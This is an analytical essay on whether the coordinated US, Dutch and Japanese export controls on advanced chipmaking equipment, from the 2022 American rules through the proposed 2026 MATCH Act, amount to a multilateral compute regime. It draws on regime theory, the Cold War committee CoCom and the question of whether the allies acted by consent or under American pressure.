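# Whether US, Dutch and Japanese Chip Controls Amount to a Multilateral Compute Regime

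## What the three governments did in 2023, and why they did it outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

Between October 2022 and September 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each began requiring a government licence to export certain advanced chipmaking machines. Most of the world's leading makers of these machines are in the three countries, and China is one of their largest markets. The machines matter for artificial intelligence because developers train and run AI systems on advanced chips, often many thousands at a time. The chips' computing power, or "compute", comes from physical goods, which a government can stop at a border.

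Some analysts see the three sets of rules as the start of an international compute regime. Others see a coalition that depends on American pressure and excludes countries that a real regime would need.

### From chipmaking tools to AI chips

AI data centres depend on a long supply chain. Toolmakers sell machines to chip factories, which make circuits, often designed by other firms, on silicon discs called wafers. Other plants package and test the chips, and data-centre operators buy the finished processors. A country that cannot buy the machines will struggle to make the chips, even if it has many factories and engineers.

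Chip factories use deposition tools to lay thin films on the wafer, lithography tools to print a pattern on it with light, etching tools to cut the pattern into the film, and inspection tools to look for faults. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from a Washington think tank, describes American firms as the only or dominant suppliers in several categories of deposition, etching and process control. The main American firms are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In lithography, Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 per cent of the 2019 world market for steppers and scanners, the machines that project the pattern. The Dutch firm ASML leads that market, and Nikon is a Japanese competitor. Tokyo Electron is Japan's largest toolmaker, and its products include machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film and develop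 it after exposure.

Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The next best, called "immersion DUV" scanners, use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) at 193 nanometres and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. "Dry" DUV machines rank below these, followed by older types. CSIS estimated that in early 2023 China's leading lithography company was more than fifteen years behind the Dutch and Japanese in the chips its DUV scanners could produce.

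### The American rules of October 2022

The United States acted first and alone on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced controls on chips and chipmaking tools. The chip controls covered advanced chips, computers containing them and anything bound for a Chinese supercomputer. The tool controls added eleven types of advanced machine to the control list. They also required a licence for any American item, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would go to a factory in China making chips beyond set thresholds. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the threshold was the 16- or 14-nanometre generation. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, even with foreign goods. The tool controls took effect on 7 October and the chip controls on 21 October.

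An export licence is a government's permission to ship a listed item. Requiring one is not in itself a ban, and the effect depends largely on how officials treat applications. The United States announced a "presumption of denial" for Chinese-owned factories, which comes close to a ban. It promised to decide case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries.

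The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), stated a military purpose for the controls. It cited China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons design, missiles and surveillance, and named AI among the applications. Officials also called the new controls "unilateral" in the rule and undertook to replace them if a multilateral export control regime adopted controls on the same items. The Commerce Department had "briefed and consulted" close allies, according to the bureau's press release that day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), but no ally acted alongside it.

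CSIS gives two reasons why the United States acted before its allies. Chinese chip companies were buying machines as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it would not bear itself. The risk was that Dutch and Japanese firms would take the sales that American firms had lost. CSIS estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines on its own, but might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

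American law did not close that gap. The October rules used the foreign direct product rule, by which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson 2023), in the New York Times, reported that the rule then covered foreign-made chips but not the machines that make them. The United States therefore needed the Netherlands and Japan to control the machines under their own laws.

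### The understanding of January 2023

The three governments reached an agreement in Washington on 27 January 2023 but did not publish it. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the governments planned no announcement and that the Netherlands and Japan might need months to settle the legal arrangements. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details remained open.

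What is known of the agreement's contents comes from unnamed sources. They told CSIS that the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China and to keep their firms from replacing the American tools that China could no longer buy. Swanson's source confirmed that the agreement covered at least some DUV machines. Including EUV was easy because the Dutch had stopped granting licences for EUV scanners to China in 2019. CSIS attributed the silence about the terms to fear of Chinese retaliation. Anyone who wants to know what the three governments promised one another has to infer it from the rules they later issued separately.

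### The Dutch list

On 8 March 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced national controls on "very specific" technologies, including the most advanced immersion DUV lithography and deposition. She did so in a letter to parliament, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), the lower house's file on arms exports. She did not mention China or the January talks by name, but wrote that conversations with "international partners" had also shown the need for extra measures. ASML announced that it would need licences for its most advanced immersion systems and, as DIGITIMES reported, expected no material effect on its financial outlook for 2023.

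The regulation followed on 30 June and took effect on 1 September 2023. As published in the official gazette, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), it forbids the export of listed equipment from the Netherlands without the minister's licence. The list is short:

- pellicles for EUV (thin covers that protect the pattern from dust) and the machines that make them;
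- lithography scanners above a set performance;
- three kinds of machine for depositing or growing films on the wafer;
- the related software and technology.

The scanner entry shows how much policy can sit in a technical note. It applies to 193-nanometre machines if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less, and it fixes how to calculate that figure:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

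Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. In air it cannot exceed 1, so a dry 193-nanometre machine cannot get below about 48 nanometres and is not controlled. Water raises that maximum, and an immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 comes out at about 36 nanometres, which is controlled. The international list that the Netherlands already applied has the same 45-nanometre limit but uses a multiplier of 0.35 instead of 0.25, which puts that scanner at 50 nanometres, outside the control. The Dutch then narrowed the entry again, to machines that align one layer on another to within 1.50 nanometres, so only the better immersion scanners needed a licence.

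The Dutch licence requirement applies to every destination outside the EU. Officials expected 24 applications at the outset and about 20 a year afterwards, from a very small number of companies. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), which announced a later widening of the list, stresses that officials judge each application separately and that the measure is not an export ban. This was true in practice at least early on, since the minister told the Tweede Kamer after the rule took effect that a few licences for China had already been granted.

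### The Japanese list

Japan announced its measure on 31 March 2023, issued the final order on 23 May and put it into force on 23 July. The trade ministry's outline of the order, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (METI, 2023), lists 23 added items: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023), in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, count 33 controlled categories of chipmaking equipment, up from 10. Their English list has the same 0.25 formula and 45-nanometre limit for lithography as the Dutch list, but not the alignment test. DIGITIMES, citing the Japanese press, wrote that the measure affected about ten Japanese suppliers.

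CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, summarised the trade minister's answers to questions on the day of the announcement in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023). According to the summary, the minister, Nishimura Yasutoshi, acknowledged exchanging views with allies, including the United States and the Netherlands, but denied that Japan was falling into line with the American rules. The controls covered all destinations and singled out no country, and exports with no risk of military use might still be approved.

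Japan's licensing procedure favours some destinations over others. Exporters can use broad bulk licences for 42 destinations but generally need an individual licence for roughly 160 others, including China, although Nakagawa and colleagues note a narrower bulk licence for established customers. According to CISTEC, the ministry arrived at the 42 by taking the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, removing Russia and Japan itself, and adding Taiwan and Singapore.

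### Why the ordinary route was closed

These governments would normally have agreed on a new control through the Wassenaar Arrangement. It began work in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the Western committee that had coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc, and has 42 member states. Members keep common lists of arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each member undertakes to control the listed items under its own law. According to the Arrangement, members take all decisions by consensus and keep their deliberations confidential. Each government alone decides whether to grant a licence.

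Russia has been a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement from the start. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments imposed heavy export controls on it outside Wassenaar, and according to CSIS, Russia made clear that it would veto changes to the Wassenaar lists. The existing lists covered EUV scanners but not immersion DUV scanners. The Dutch minister, Schreinemacher, told parliament that a multilateral control would be the most effective and that the Netherlands would propose one, but that consensus was unlikely because Russia could block it. An agreed Wassenaar entry would also have passed automatically into the EU's common list. She wanted the technology controlled as soon as possible, so she set up a national list in parallel. Nishimura likewise promised to work towards having Japan's measure reflected in Wassenaar.

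Russia's veto is a good explanation for the national lists, but it does not explain the secrecy, and it was not Wassenaar's only limitation. Even with Russia's consent, Wassenaar could not have delivered all that Washington wanted, because a member that lists a machine can still license its sale to China. Wassenaar also lacks some countries that matter. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* points out that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which all have sizeable chip industries, are not members.

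The deadlock is also partial. Members still meet, and they updated the lists again at the December 2025 plenary, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), but contested items get blocked. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, records that a Russian veto stopped several additions and that a growing number of states, and the EU, then adopted controls on items discussed at Wassenaar. In late 2024 the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). So adopting controls outside Wassenaar, as the Dutch and Japanese did in 2023, has since become fairly common.

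### The complaint from within the EU

Critics in Europe accused the Netherlands of making a private bargain with Washington in the January understanding, even though trade policy towards the rest of the world belongs exclusively to the EU. Duchâtel (2023) rejected the charge in *Europe in the New World of Export Controls*, arguing that granting export licences is a national power and that a member state may also require licences for dual-use goods that are not on the common EU list. Duchâtel cited a 2009 regulation that the EU had already replaced, but the conclusion holds under its successor, Regulation 2021/821. Article 9 lets a member state add items on grounds of public security or human rights, and the Dutch regulation rests on that article. The Dutch government has to inform the European Commission and the other member states, which may then adopt the control themselves. Schreinemacher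 doubted that many would do so at once, because few of them had such machines to export, and no one had yet used the provision.

A second criticism, which is harder to dismiss, was that the Dutch were using export controls, which Europe reserves for military risks, to help the United States keep a general lead in technology. Duchâtel thought this unfounded too, since the same AI chips have civilian and military uses and nobody can verify how China will use them. The regulation does cite weapons and public security as its grounds. But the letter of 8 March gives the Dutch framework three aims, and only the first concerns military use. The others are to avoid unwanted strategic dependence and to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

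Legally, each government acted on its own authority, and no public text binds any of them to the other two. The American rules cover AI chips as well as chipmaking machines, whereas the Dutch and Japanese lists of 2023 cover only the machines and related items. It is therefore an open question whether three sets of national rules, coordinated in private, amount to a regime, and if so, whether that regime covers compute or only the tools used to produce it.

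## What a multilateral regime is, and how far this arrangement is one

Whether three national rulebooks make a regime depends on how much the word demands. Scholars of international relations commonly use the definition that Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, set out to introduce a collection of essays. A regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the participants' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Each part has its own meaning:

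- principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right;
- norms are standards of behaviour, put in terms of rights and obligations;
- rules tell states specifically what to do or not to do;
- decision-making procedures are the usual practices for making and carrying out collective choices.

A regime's principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures can all be implicit, so it needs neither a treaty nor a published text, but it must outlast shifts in power and interest. Krasner distinguishes regimes from one-off agreements, and expects members to sometimes give up short-term gains because they trust the others to do the same later. Governments can rewrite a regime's rules and procedures and still have the same regime, but if they abandon its principles and norms, they have ended or replaced it.

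A regime could be useful for controlling chipmaking tools. Commercially, each of the three countries does best if the other two stop selling to China while its own firms keep selling, but if all three act on that, China can buy whatever it wants. In Krasner's collection, several contributors thought regimes could make a difference when states acting separately all end up worse off, as they would here. Another contributor, Susan Strange, thought the concept misleading because the arrangements people call regimes are easily upset when bargaining power or perceived interests change.

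The political scientist Robert Keohane defines multilateralism loosely, as "the practice of co-ordinating national policies in groups of three or more states". Ruggie (1992), in *Multilateralism*, objects that this definition covers only the number of participants. In Ruggie's stricter sense, states coordinate by general principles that set the proper conduct for a class of actions, regardless of any party's interests or the needs of the moment. Under most-favoured-nation treatment in trade, for example, a country that lowers a tariff for one member must lower it for all.

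Ruggie's counterexample is the trade system that Germany built from 1934 through separate bargains, each fixing goods, quantities and prices with one partner. The system involved many states and, in Ruggie's view, meets Krasner's definition of a regime, but it had no general principle. A regime therefore need not be multilateral in the strict sense.

"Plurilateral" describes a group's size and openness. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a report for the US Congress, traces the term to the World Trade Organization, where it refers to small groups of more than two. In export controls, Casey uses "plurilateral" for relatively closed groups whose members have closely related interests, and "multilateral" for regimes that many states can join if they meet the conditions. Plurilateral coordination can be ad hoc or run through a standing institution.

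The 2023 arrangement passes Keohane's test, since three states coordinated their policies, and it is plurilateral in Casey's sense. Wolf, who had earlier run export administration at the US Commerce Department, wrote in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* (2023) that this was probably the first time since the Cold War that allies had jointly controlled specific items against a particular country, outside the established regimes, without an invasion prompting them. It is harder to say whether the arrangement is a regime, and whether it is multilateral in Ruggie's sense.

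### CoCom as a yardstick

CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, is a useful comparison because it was also informal and secretive. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how it worked. CoCom began operating on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953. It rested on no treaty, and according to the chapter, it is doubtful that a written understanding ever existed. Members had no legal duty to take part or follow its decisions, and the committee had no power to enforce them.

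CoCom's members nevertheless kept three common lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The industrial list divided items into those under embargo, those members could sell in limited quantities, and those whose use they had to monitor after the sale. CoCom did not publish the lists, but outsiders could infer much of their content from national ones. Members reviewed the lists every few years. The 1979 review had deadlines for proposals and counterproposals, followed by two rounds of negotiation.

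CoCom representatives sat in continuous session in Paris. Once a week they considered requests to sell embargoed items as exceptions. Approval had to be unanimous, so any member could block another's sale, a power that Wassenaar members lack, as the Arms Control Association points out. Exceptions still became common. Their value rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and the United States, reputedly the strictest member, made about half of the requests. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to the National Academies, Washington persuaded its partners to allow no more exceptions for embargoed exports to the Soviet Union. Members thus had a procedure for loosening or tightening their licensing together.

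CoCom also lasted, as Krasner's definition requires. American economic power held it together at first. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times Western Europe's trade with the East, and a later American law threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped restricted goods. By 1979 the United States had lost that leverage, but the Europeans and the Japanese still found the committee useful.

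Casey notes that specialists today would not call CoCom multilateral, despite its full name, because its members set it up against the Soviet Union and its allies. Ruggie's essay suggests a more generous reading. He treats NATO as a partial case of multilateralism, since it was in practice directed at one state but its obligations applied to every member in the same way. CoCom's common lists and equal vetoes fit that description fairly well. If CoCom was a regime, then secrecy, informality and a common adversary do not disqualify the 2023 arrangement. The arrangement still fails the test of having a published text, but that failure is not decisive.

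### The three rulebooks compared

Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, compared American export control powers with those of several allies as of March 2025. The table draws mainly on their work.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names China | Yes | No | No |
| Licences for listed tools | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced factories | Case by case | Case by case; reportedly no presumption of denial |
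| Unlisted goods for advanced chip factories | Licence needed for American items | No control, unless for weapons, certain military uses or surveillance | No control, unless for weapons or certain military uses |
| Citizens' help to such factories | Licence needed | No equivalent control | No equivalent control |
| Named companies | Long list, including major Chinese chip and AI firms | No list | Short list, limited to weapons and certain military uses |
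| Foreign-made goods | Covered if made with American technology, under set conditions | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The control lists are the closest match, and they partly meet the test of a common list. The Dutch and Japanese lists of 2023 share a formula for lithography machines, and all three governments have since added items. The United States widened its controls in October 2023 and again on 2 December 2024. On 15 January 2025 the Dutch government announced that it would add measuring and testing equipment, and two days later Japan announced plans to add 21 items, including more chipmaking tools. That timing suggests coordination, but each government still edits its own list, and none has announced a joint schedule of reviews like CoCom's.

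The three countries' licensing policies do not meet the standard for a multilateral regime. Dutch and Japanese officials may often refuse the same sales as the Americans, but no public rule obliges them to, and no partner can veto a licence that another grants.

Only the American rules name China. The Dutch and Japanese rules are worded neutrally partly for diplomatic reasons, but also because the allies' systems grew out of multilateral agreements on weapons proliferation. Wassenaar's founding document rules out controls directed against any state or group of states. German officials told Allen and Goldston that their country can restrict exports to a single destination only through sanctions, and EU sanctions need unanimity. By Ruggie's standard, the neutral wording counts in favour of calling the allies' rules multilateral, since a rule for all destinations is closer to a general principle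 than a rule for one.

### Powers the allies lack

The remaining rows of the table matter because list-based controls don't apply to unlisted machines. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker can send an advanced Chinese chip factory an unlisted machine that an American competitor would need a licence to send, unless an American rule also applies to it. Wolf warned of this in testimony to a US Senate committee in February 2023, saying that the deal would not cover the activities of Dutch or Japanese citizens, would not restrict named companies, and would reportedly not cover the production of chipmaking tools inside China.

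Servicing, which is partially covered at best, shows how the gap arises. Advanced machines need engineers and spare parts for years after the sale. American law has long restricted citizens' support for weapons of mass destruction, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department declared that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to such support. The allies have similar powers over weapons-related services but do not interpret them as covering chipmaking. In Japan a new interpretation might not be enough. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) explains that Japanese law does not cover a Japanese engineer who lives and works abroad, and that parliament would have to amend it. The Dutch government has reportedly restricted servicing in another way, by declining to renew an ASML licence to service machines in China and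 supply parts for them.

The arrangement is not multilateral in its controls on named companies. In December 2024 alone, the United States added 140 companies to its Entity List, which requires a licence for sales to particular buyers. The EU and its member states have no such list and would have to use sanctions instead. Japan has one and added 42 names in January 2025, but it covers only weapons and certain military uses. As of March 2025, Allen and Goldston found no ally that had publicly put such controls on Chinese AI and chip firms.

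Japan also has no general control over re-exports. Once a machine has legally left for a second country, the trade ministry depends on the exporter's goodwill to learn where it goes next. Firms can also work around a national rule by moving production abroad. After Japan began requiring individual licences in 2019 for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite.

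Missing legal powers only partly explain the allies' reticence. Both allies used existing laws to create their 2023 lists and could lengthen those lists in the same way. Allen and Goldston conclude that the reticence also reflects either poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will.

### What the trade figures show

Sales of chipmaking tools to China stayed large. Chinese imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data that Allen and Goldston cite. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan. The 2023 months fell almost entirely before the allies' controls took effect, and Allen and Goldston attribute the surge to stockpiling. In the first three quarters of 2024, with all three countries' controls in force, China still accounted for about half of Japan's sales of these tools.

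The first figure is good evidence of the harm done by the delay. The second is weaker evidence of misalignment, because it includes older machines that all three governments allow their firms to sell. Measuring the gap properly would require sales data broken down by machine, buyer and the seller's nationality, to identify the Dutch and Japanese sales that American rules would have forbidden.

### Purpose, meetings and breaches

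The three governments' purposes overlap. In September 2022 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The Dutch defence ministry had concluded in 2020 that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day face advanced weapons. But the Dutch also want to protect their technological position, and Japan said in 2023 that it was not aligning with the American measures. The three governments have no joint statement of aims, so the arrangement partly meets the test of a common purpose.

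The three countries have no publicly known standing body. Japan and the United States discuss export controls through a bilateral commercial partnership, and in February 2025 their leaders agreed to keep talking about aligning policies. Neither channel includes the Dutch or makes decisions for all three countries. The arrangement therefore fails this test, and this is where it differs most from CoCom, which met weekly.

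The three countries also have no known joint way to detect and respond to breaches. The older bodies were weak here too. Wassenaar members report certain transfers twice a year, but CSIS notes that they cannot force one another to comply. In the 1980s, American intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers. Pressure from the United States and other allies then led Japan to tighten its law. Because CoCom had a common list, though, the sale was clearly a breach. Under the current arrangement, a Dutch or Japanese firm that makes a sale forbidden only by American rules breaks no shared rule.

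### Signs that a regime is forming

The best evidence for a regime is that states have begun to treat matching controls as something they owe one another. In September 2024 the United States created a licence exception that allowed exporters to ship certain advanced technologies without a licence to countries with equivalent controls on them. The exception made reciprocity part of US law, because a country that adopts the controls gets easier trade in return.

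Other governments were also expanding their national controls. Germany added wafer-inspection and dry-etching equipment to its national list in July 2024, and German officials told Allen and Goldston that the aim was to align with the United States. Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for a new type of transistor that September, and the Dutch added quantum and chip items in October. Spain, France and Italy also adopted national controls outside the multilateral regimes.

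In 2025 the EU added items that Wassenaar had been unable to adopt, including chipmaking equipment, to its common control list. Until then, the list had compiled what the multilateral regimes agreed. The update turned scattered national measures into an EU-wide licence requirement, which makes the arrangement more than an American project. However, national governments still decide whether to grant each licence and could in principle approve every application.

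In Krasner's terms, the arrangement has overlapping principles, partly matching rules and the beginnings of a norm that partners should control what the others control and not take the sales the others lose. It has no known procedure for collective choice. Even under the licence exception, Washington decides whose controls count as equivalent, whereas CoCom would have needed a unanimous vote. The arrangement is not multilateral in Ruggie's strict sense, because the same obligations do not bind all three members. "Ad hoc plurilateral coordination" describes it best, though there are signs that a wider regime is forming around it.

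## Whether the Dutch and Japanese controls rest on consent or on pressure

The Netherlands and Japan adopted their controls under their own laws, but critics argue that they had little choice. The argument has three premises:

- the United States can apply its own law to machines that Dutch and Japanese firms make;
- it has used this power on foreign firms, or threatened to;
- without that pressure, the two allies would not have restricted their exports as far as they did.

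If all three hold, Washington imposed at least part of the alignment, though not necessarily all of it. A government can have its own reasons for a control and still go further than it would have chosen freely.

### How American law reaches a foreign machine

One way a foreign machine can fall under American rules is through its American parts. The rules apply if parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination make up a large enough share of the machine's value. For China the threshold is normally 25 per cent. Suppose a Dutch scanner costs €60 million and contains €9 million of such parts. Their share is 15 per cent, so the rules do not apply. If the Commerce Department lowers the threshold to zero for that type of scanner, the same machine comes under American rules.

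The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on the technology used to make a product rather than the value of its parts. It covers goods made directly with certain American software or technology, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. In 2020 Washington used the rule to stop foreign chip factories from supplying the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

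The foreign direct product rule did not cover chipmaking machines in October 2022, but on 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department extended it to listed types bound for China. The rule can now cover a machine merely because it contains a chip made with American technology. Chip factories almost everywhere use American tools or design software, so few modern machines of those types fall outside the rule.

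The December 2024 rule exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. An exempted government decides on its own firms' licences, but the US Commerce Department can end the exemption at will by amending the list of countries.

These claims have practical force because allied machines depend on American suppliers. ASML's light sources, for example, come from Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013. A toolmaker that defied an American order could lose parts as well as face penalties. But American rules did not yet reliably cover allied firms in January 2023, when the three governments reached their understanding. Washington could threaten to change the rules, but it had not done so. The coercion argument is therefore weaker for the 2023 lists than for what followed.

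### The 1970i and 1980i scanners

Two of ASML's immersion scanners, the 1970i and 1980i, show how an American claim can turn into a Dutch control. Both print finely enough to meet the 45-nanometre criterion for control in the 2023 Dutch list, but they align layers less precisely than the 1.50 nanometres it also requires, so ASML could ship them to China without a Dutch licence.

In October 2023 the United States claimed jurisdiction over two ASML models of immersion scanner on the basis of their American parts. The new rule covered scanners that align layers to between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres and contain any American parts, if the buyer was a factory making advanced chips. It exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself, so the Dutch could displace American jurisdiction by adopting the control. Until they did, ASML needed an American licence to send either model to an advanced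 Chinese factory, but not to a less advanced one.

Chinese buyers meanwhile stocked up on lithography machines. China accounted for 49 per cent of ASML's system sales in each of the first two quarters of 2024, up from 29 per cent in all of 2023. These figures include other models and some deliveries on older orders, so they show the general rush but not China's purchases of these two scanners specifically.

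On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government announced that it would require its own licence for both models from the following day. ASML then applied for licences from the Dutch government instead of the US government. The Dutch requirement was wider than the American one, because it covered every destination outside the EU and every kind of factory. The government told parliament that its policy addressed the security risks of uncontrolled exports.

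Those risks may have grown, as the trade minister argued. But the Dutch had left these models uncontrolled a year earlier, and the most visible change since then was the American claim. This is good evidence that the Dutch would not have gone as far on their own, or at least not as soon. It also shows that they wanted to keep making the decisions themselves.

### Threats over sales and servicing

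Washington also applied pressure without changing any rule. On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence to ship two newer scanners to China. Bloomberg reported that ASML had already cancelled some shipments at American officials' request.

In 2024 the dispute widened to servicing. Stopping maintenance and software updates can gradually impair a factory that already has its machines. American officials asked the allies to limit servicing in China. In July, according to Bloomberg, they told allies they were considering using the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. This warning preceded the Dutch decision not to renew a servicing licence, the December 2024 exemption, and the new Dutch and Japanese control items of January 2025.

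Japan faced threats from both the United States and China. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned Tokyo of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. Japan nevertheless announced more controls four months later. It may have feared American measures more than Chinese ones, or it may have judged the controls worth the risk, and the order of events is consistent with either explanation.

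### The allies' own reasons

The main objection to the coercion argument is that the allies had their own security reasons. The Dutch cabinet adopted its framework for judging exports of chip technology on 18 December 2020, almost two years before the American rules of October 2022. In the letter disclosing the framework, the government explained that officials weigh each case against its three aims and that the weighing can change over time. When the government announced the wider controls of March 2023, it called them necessary for national and international security.

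The framework's date is weaker evidence than it looks, because American pressure began even earlier. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Trump administration had lobbied the Dutch hard to stop ASML from shipping an EUV scanner to China. The Dutch did not renew the licence for that sale after it lapsed in 2019. The framework, adopted the following year, may reflect an independent Dutch view, one formed in conversation with Washington, or both.

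The limits of the allies' controls are better evidence of their motives. In 2023 neither ally copied the American rules on named companies, unlisted goods or citizens' work, and the Dutch wrote their control on scanners narrowly. Governments that merely took orders would have matched the American rules more closely, as would governments that fully shared the American view, at least where their laws allowed it. The best explanation is that both allies agreed with the United States about the most advanced machines, and that pressure accounts for part of what they added later. The public evidence for this is much stronger for the Netherlands than for Japan.

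### What the MATCH Act would do

A bill now before Congress would turn the threat into a legal duty. Representative Baumgartner and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026. As introduced, it would work in four steps:

1. Within 60 days of the act becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines and factories to restrict.
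2. Starting immediately, they negotiate with every allied country that makes such machines.
3. By day 150, they either certify to Congress that all these countries have matching controls or name those that do not.
4. For each country they name, they must apply American controls to its machines.

The bill would stop sales of all immersion DUV scanners to China, including models that align layers too loosely to have fallen under Dutch or American controls. It also lists certain etching and deposition machines, whatever their performance. Existing foreign-owned plants in China would be exempt.

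A separate, broader ban would apply to Chinese factories that make advanced chips and to the facilities of certain companies. Allied firms could not sell these facilities any item subject to American law, or service such items there. The bill's opening findings list 15 Chinese companies, including Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and the toolmakers NAURA, AMEC and SMEE. The binding definitions name Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, and also cover every Chinese toolmaker and a wide range of affiliates.

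Baumgartner offered a milder version later in April, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | As introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing restricted factories | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
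| Immersion DUV scanners | All, by name | Through entries in the American control list |
| Chinese companies in the findings | 15 named | None named |

Both versions allow the extension only if it serves American security and an ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards full alignment. An ally could therefore not gain time just by continuing to negotiate. American officials would also judge whether the ally's controls had the same practical effect as American ones. They could lift American controls from a country that complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that it had weakened its rules.

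The substitute is milder on deadlines and licences, but more explicit about enforcement. One method it lists for officials is removing the existing exemptions for allies, which would undo the December 2024 compromise. It would also have officials write to the heads of allied toolmakers, setting out their legal obligations and the penalties for violations.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House Speaker Mike Johnson had spoken of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses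 Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico.

*الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, cites unnamed people who said Scott's approval was the last the measures needed and who expected the text to come out within days. The leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the MATCH Act in the final package with only slight changes, one of which would let ASML and others service restricted machines with American permission. The length of the deadline is less clear, because *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives it as 150 days, which is the figure in the original bill but not in the House substitute. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, so the act was not yet law on 5 December.

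### The arguments over the bill

Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026) described the sponsors' goal as putting ASML and Tokyo Electron under the tougher curbs that already bind their American competitors. The sponsors' security case is that a gap in one country's rules weakens the other two countries' rules. There is also a commercial case. The House substitute forbids officials to use the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones, which makes it harder to present the bill purely as a security measure.

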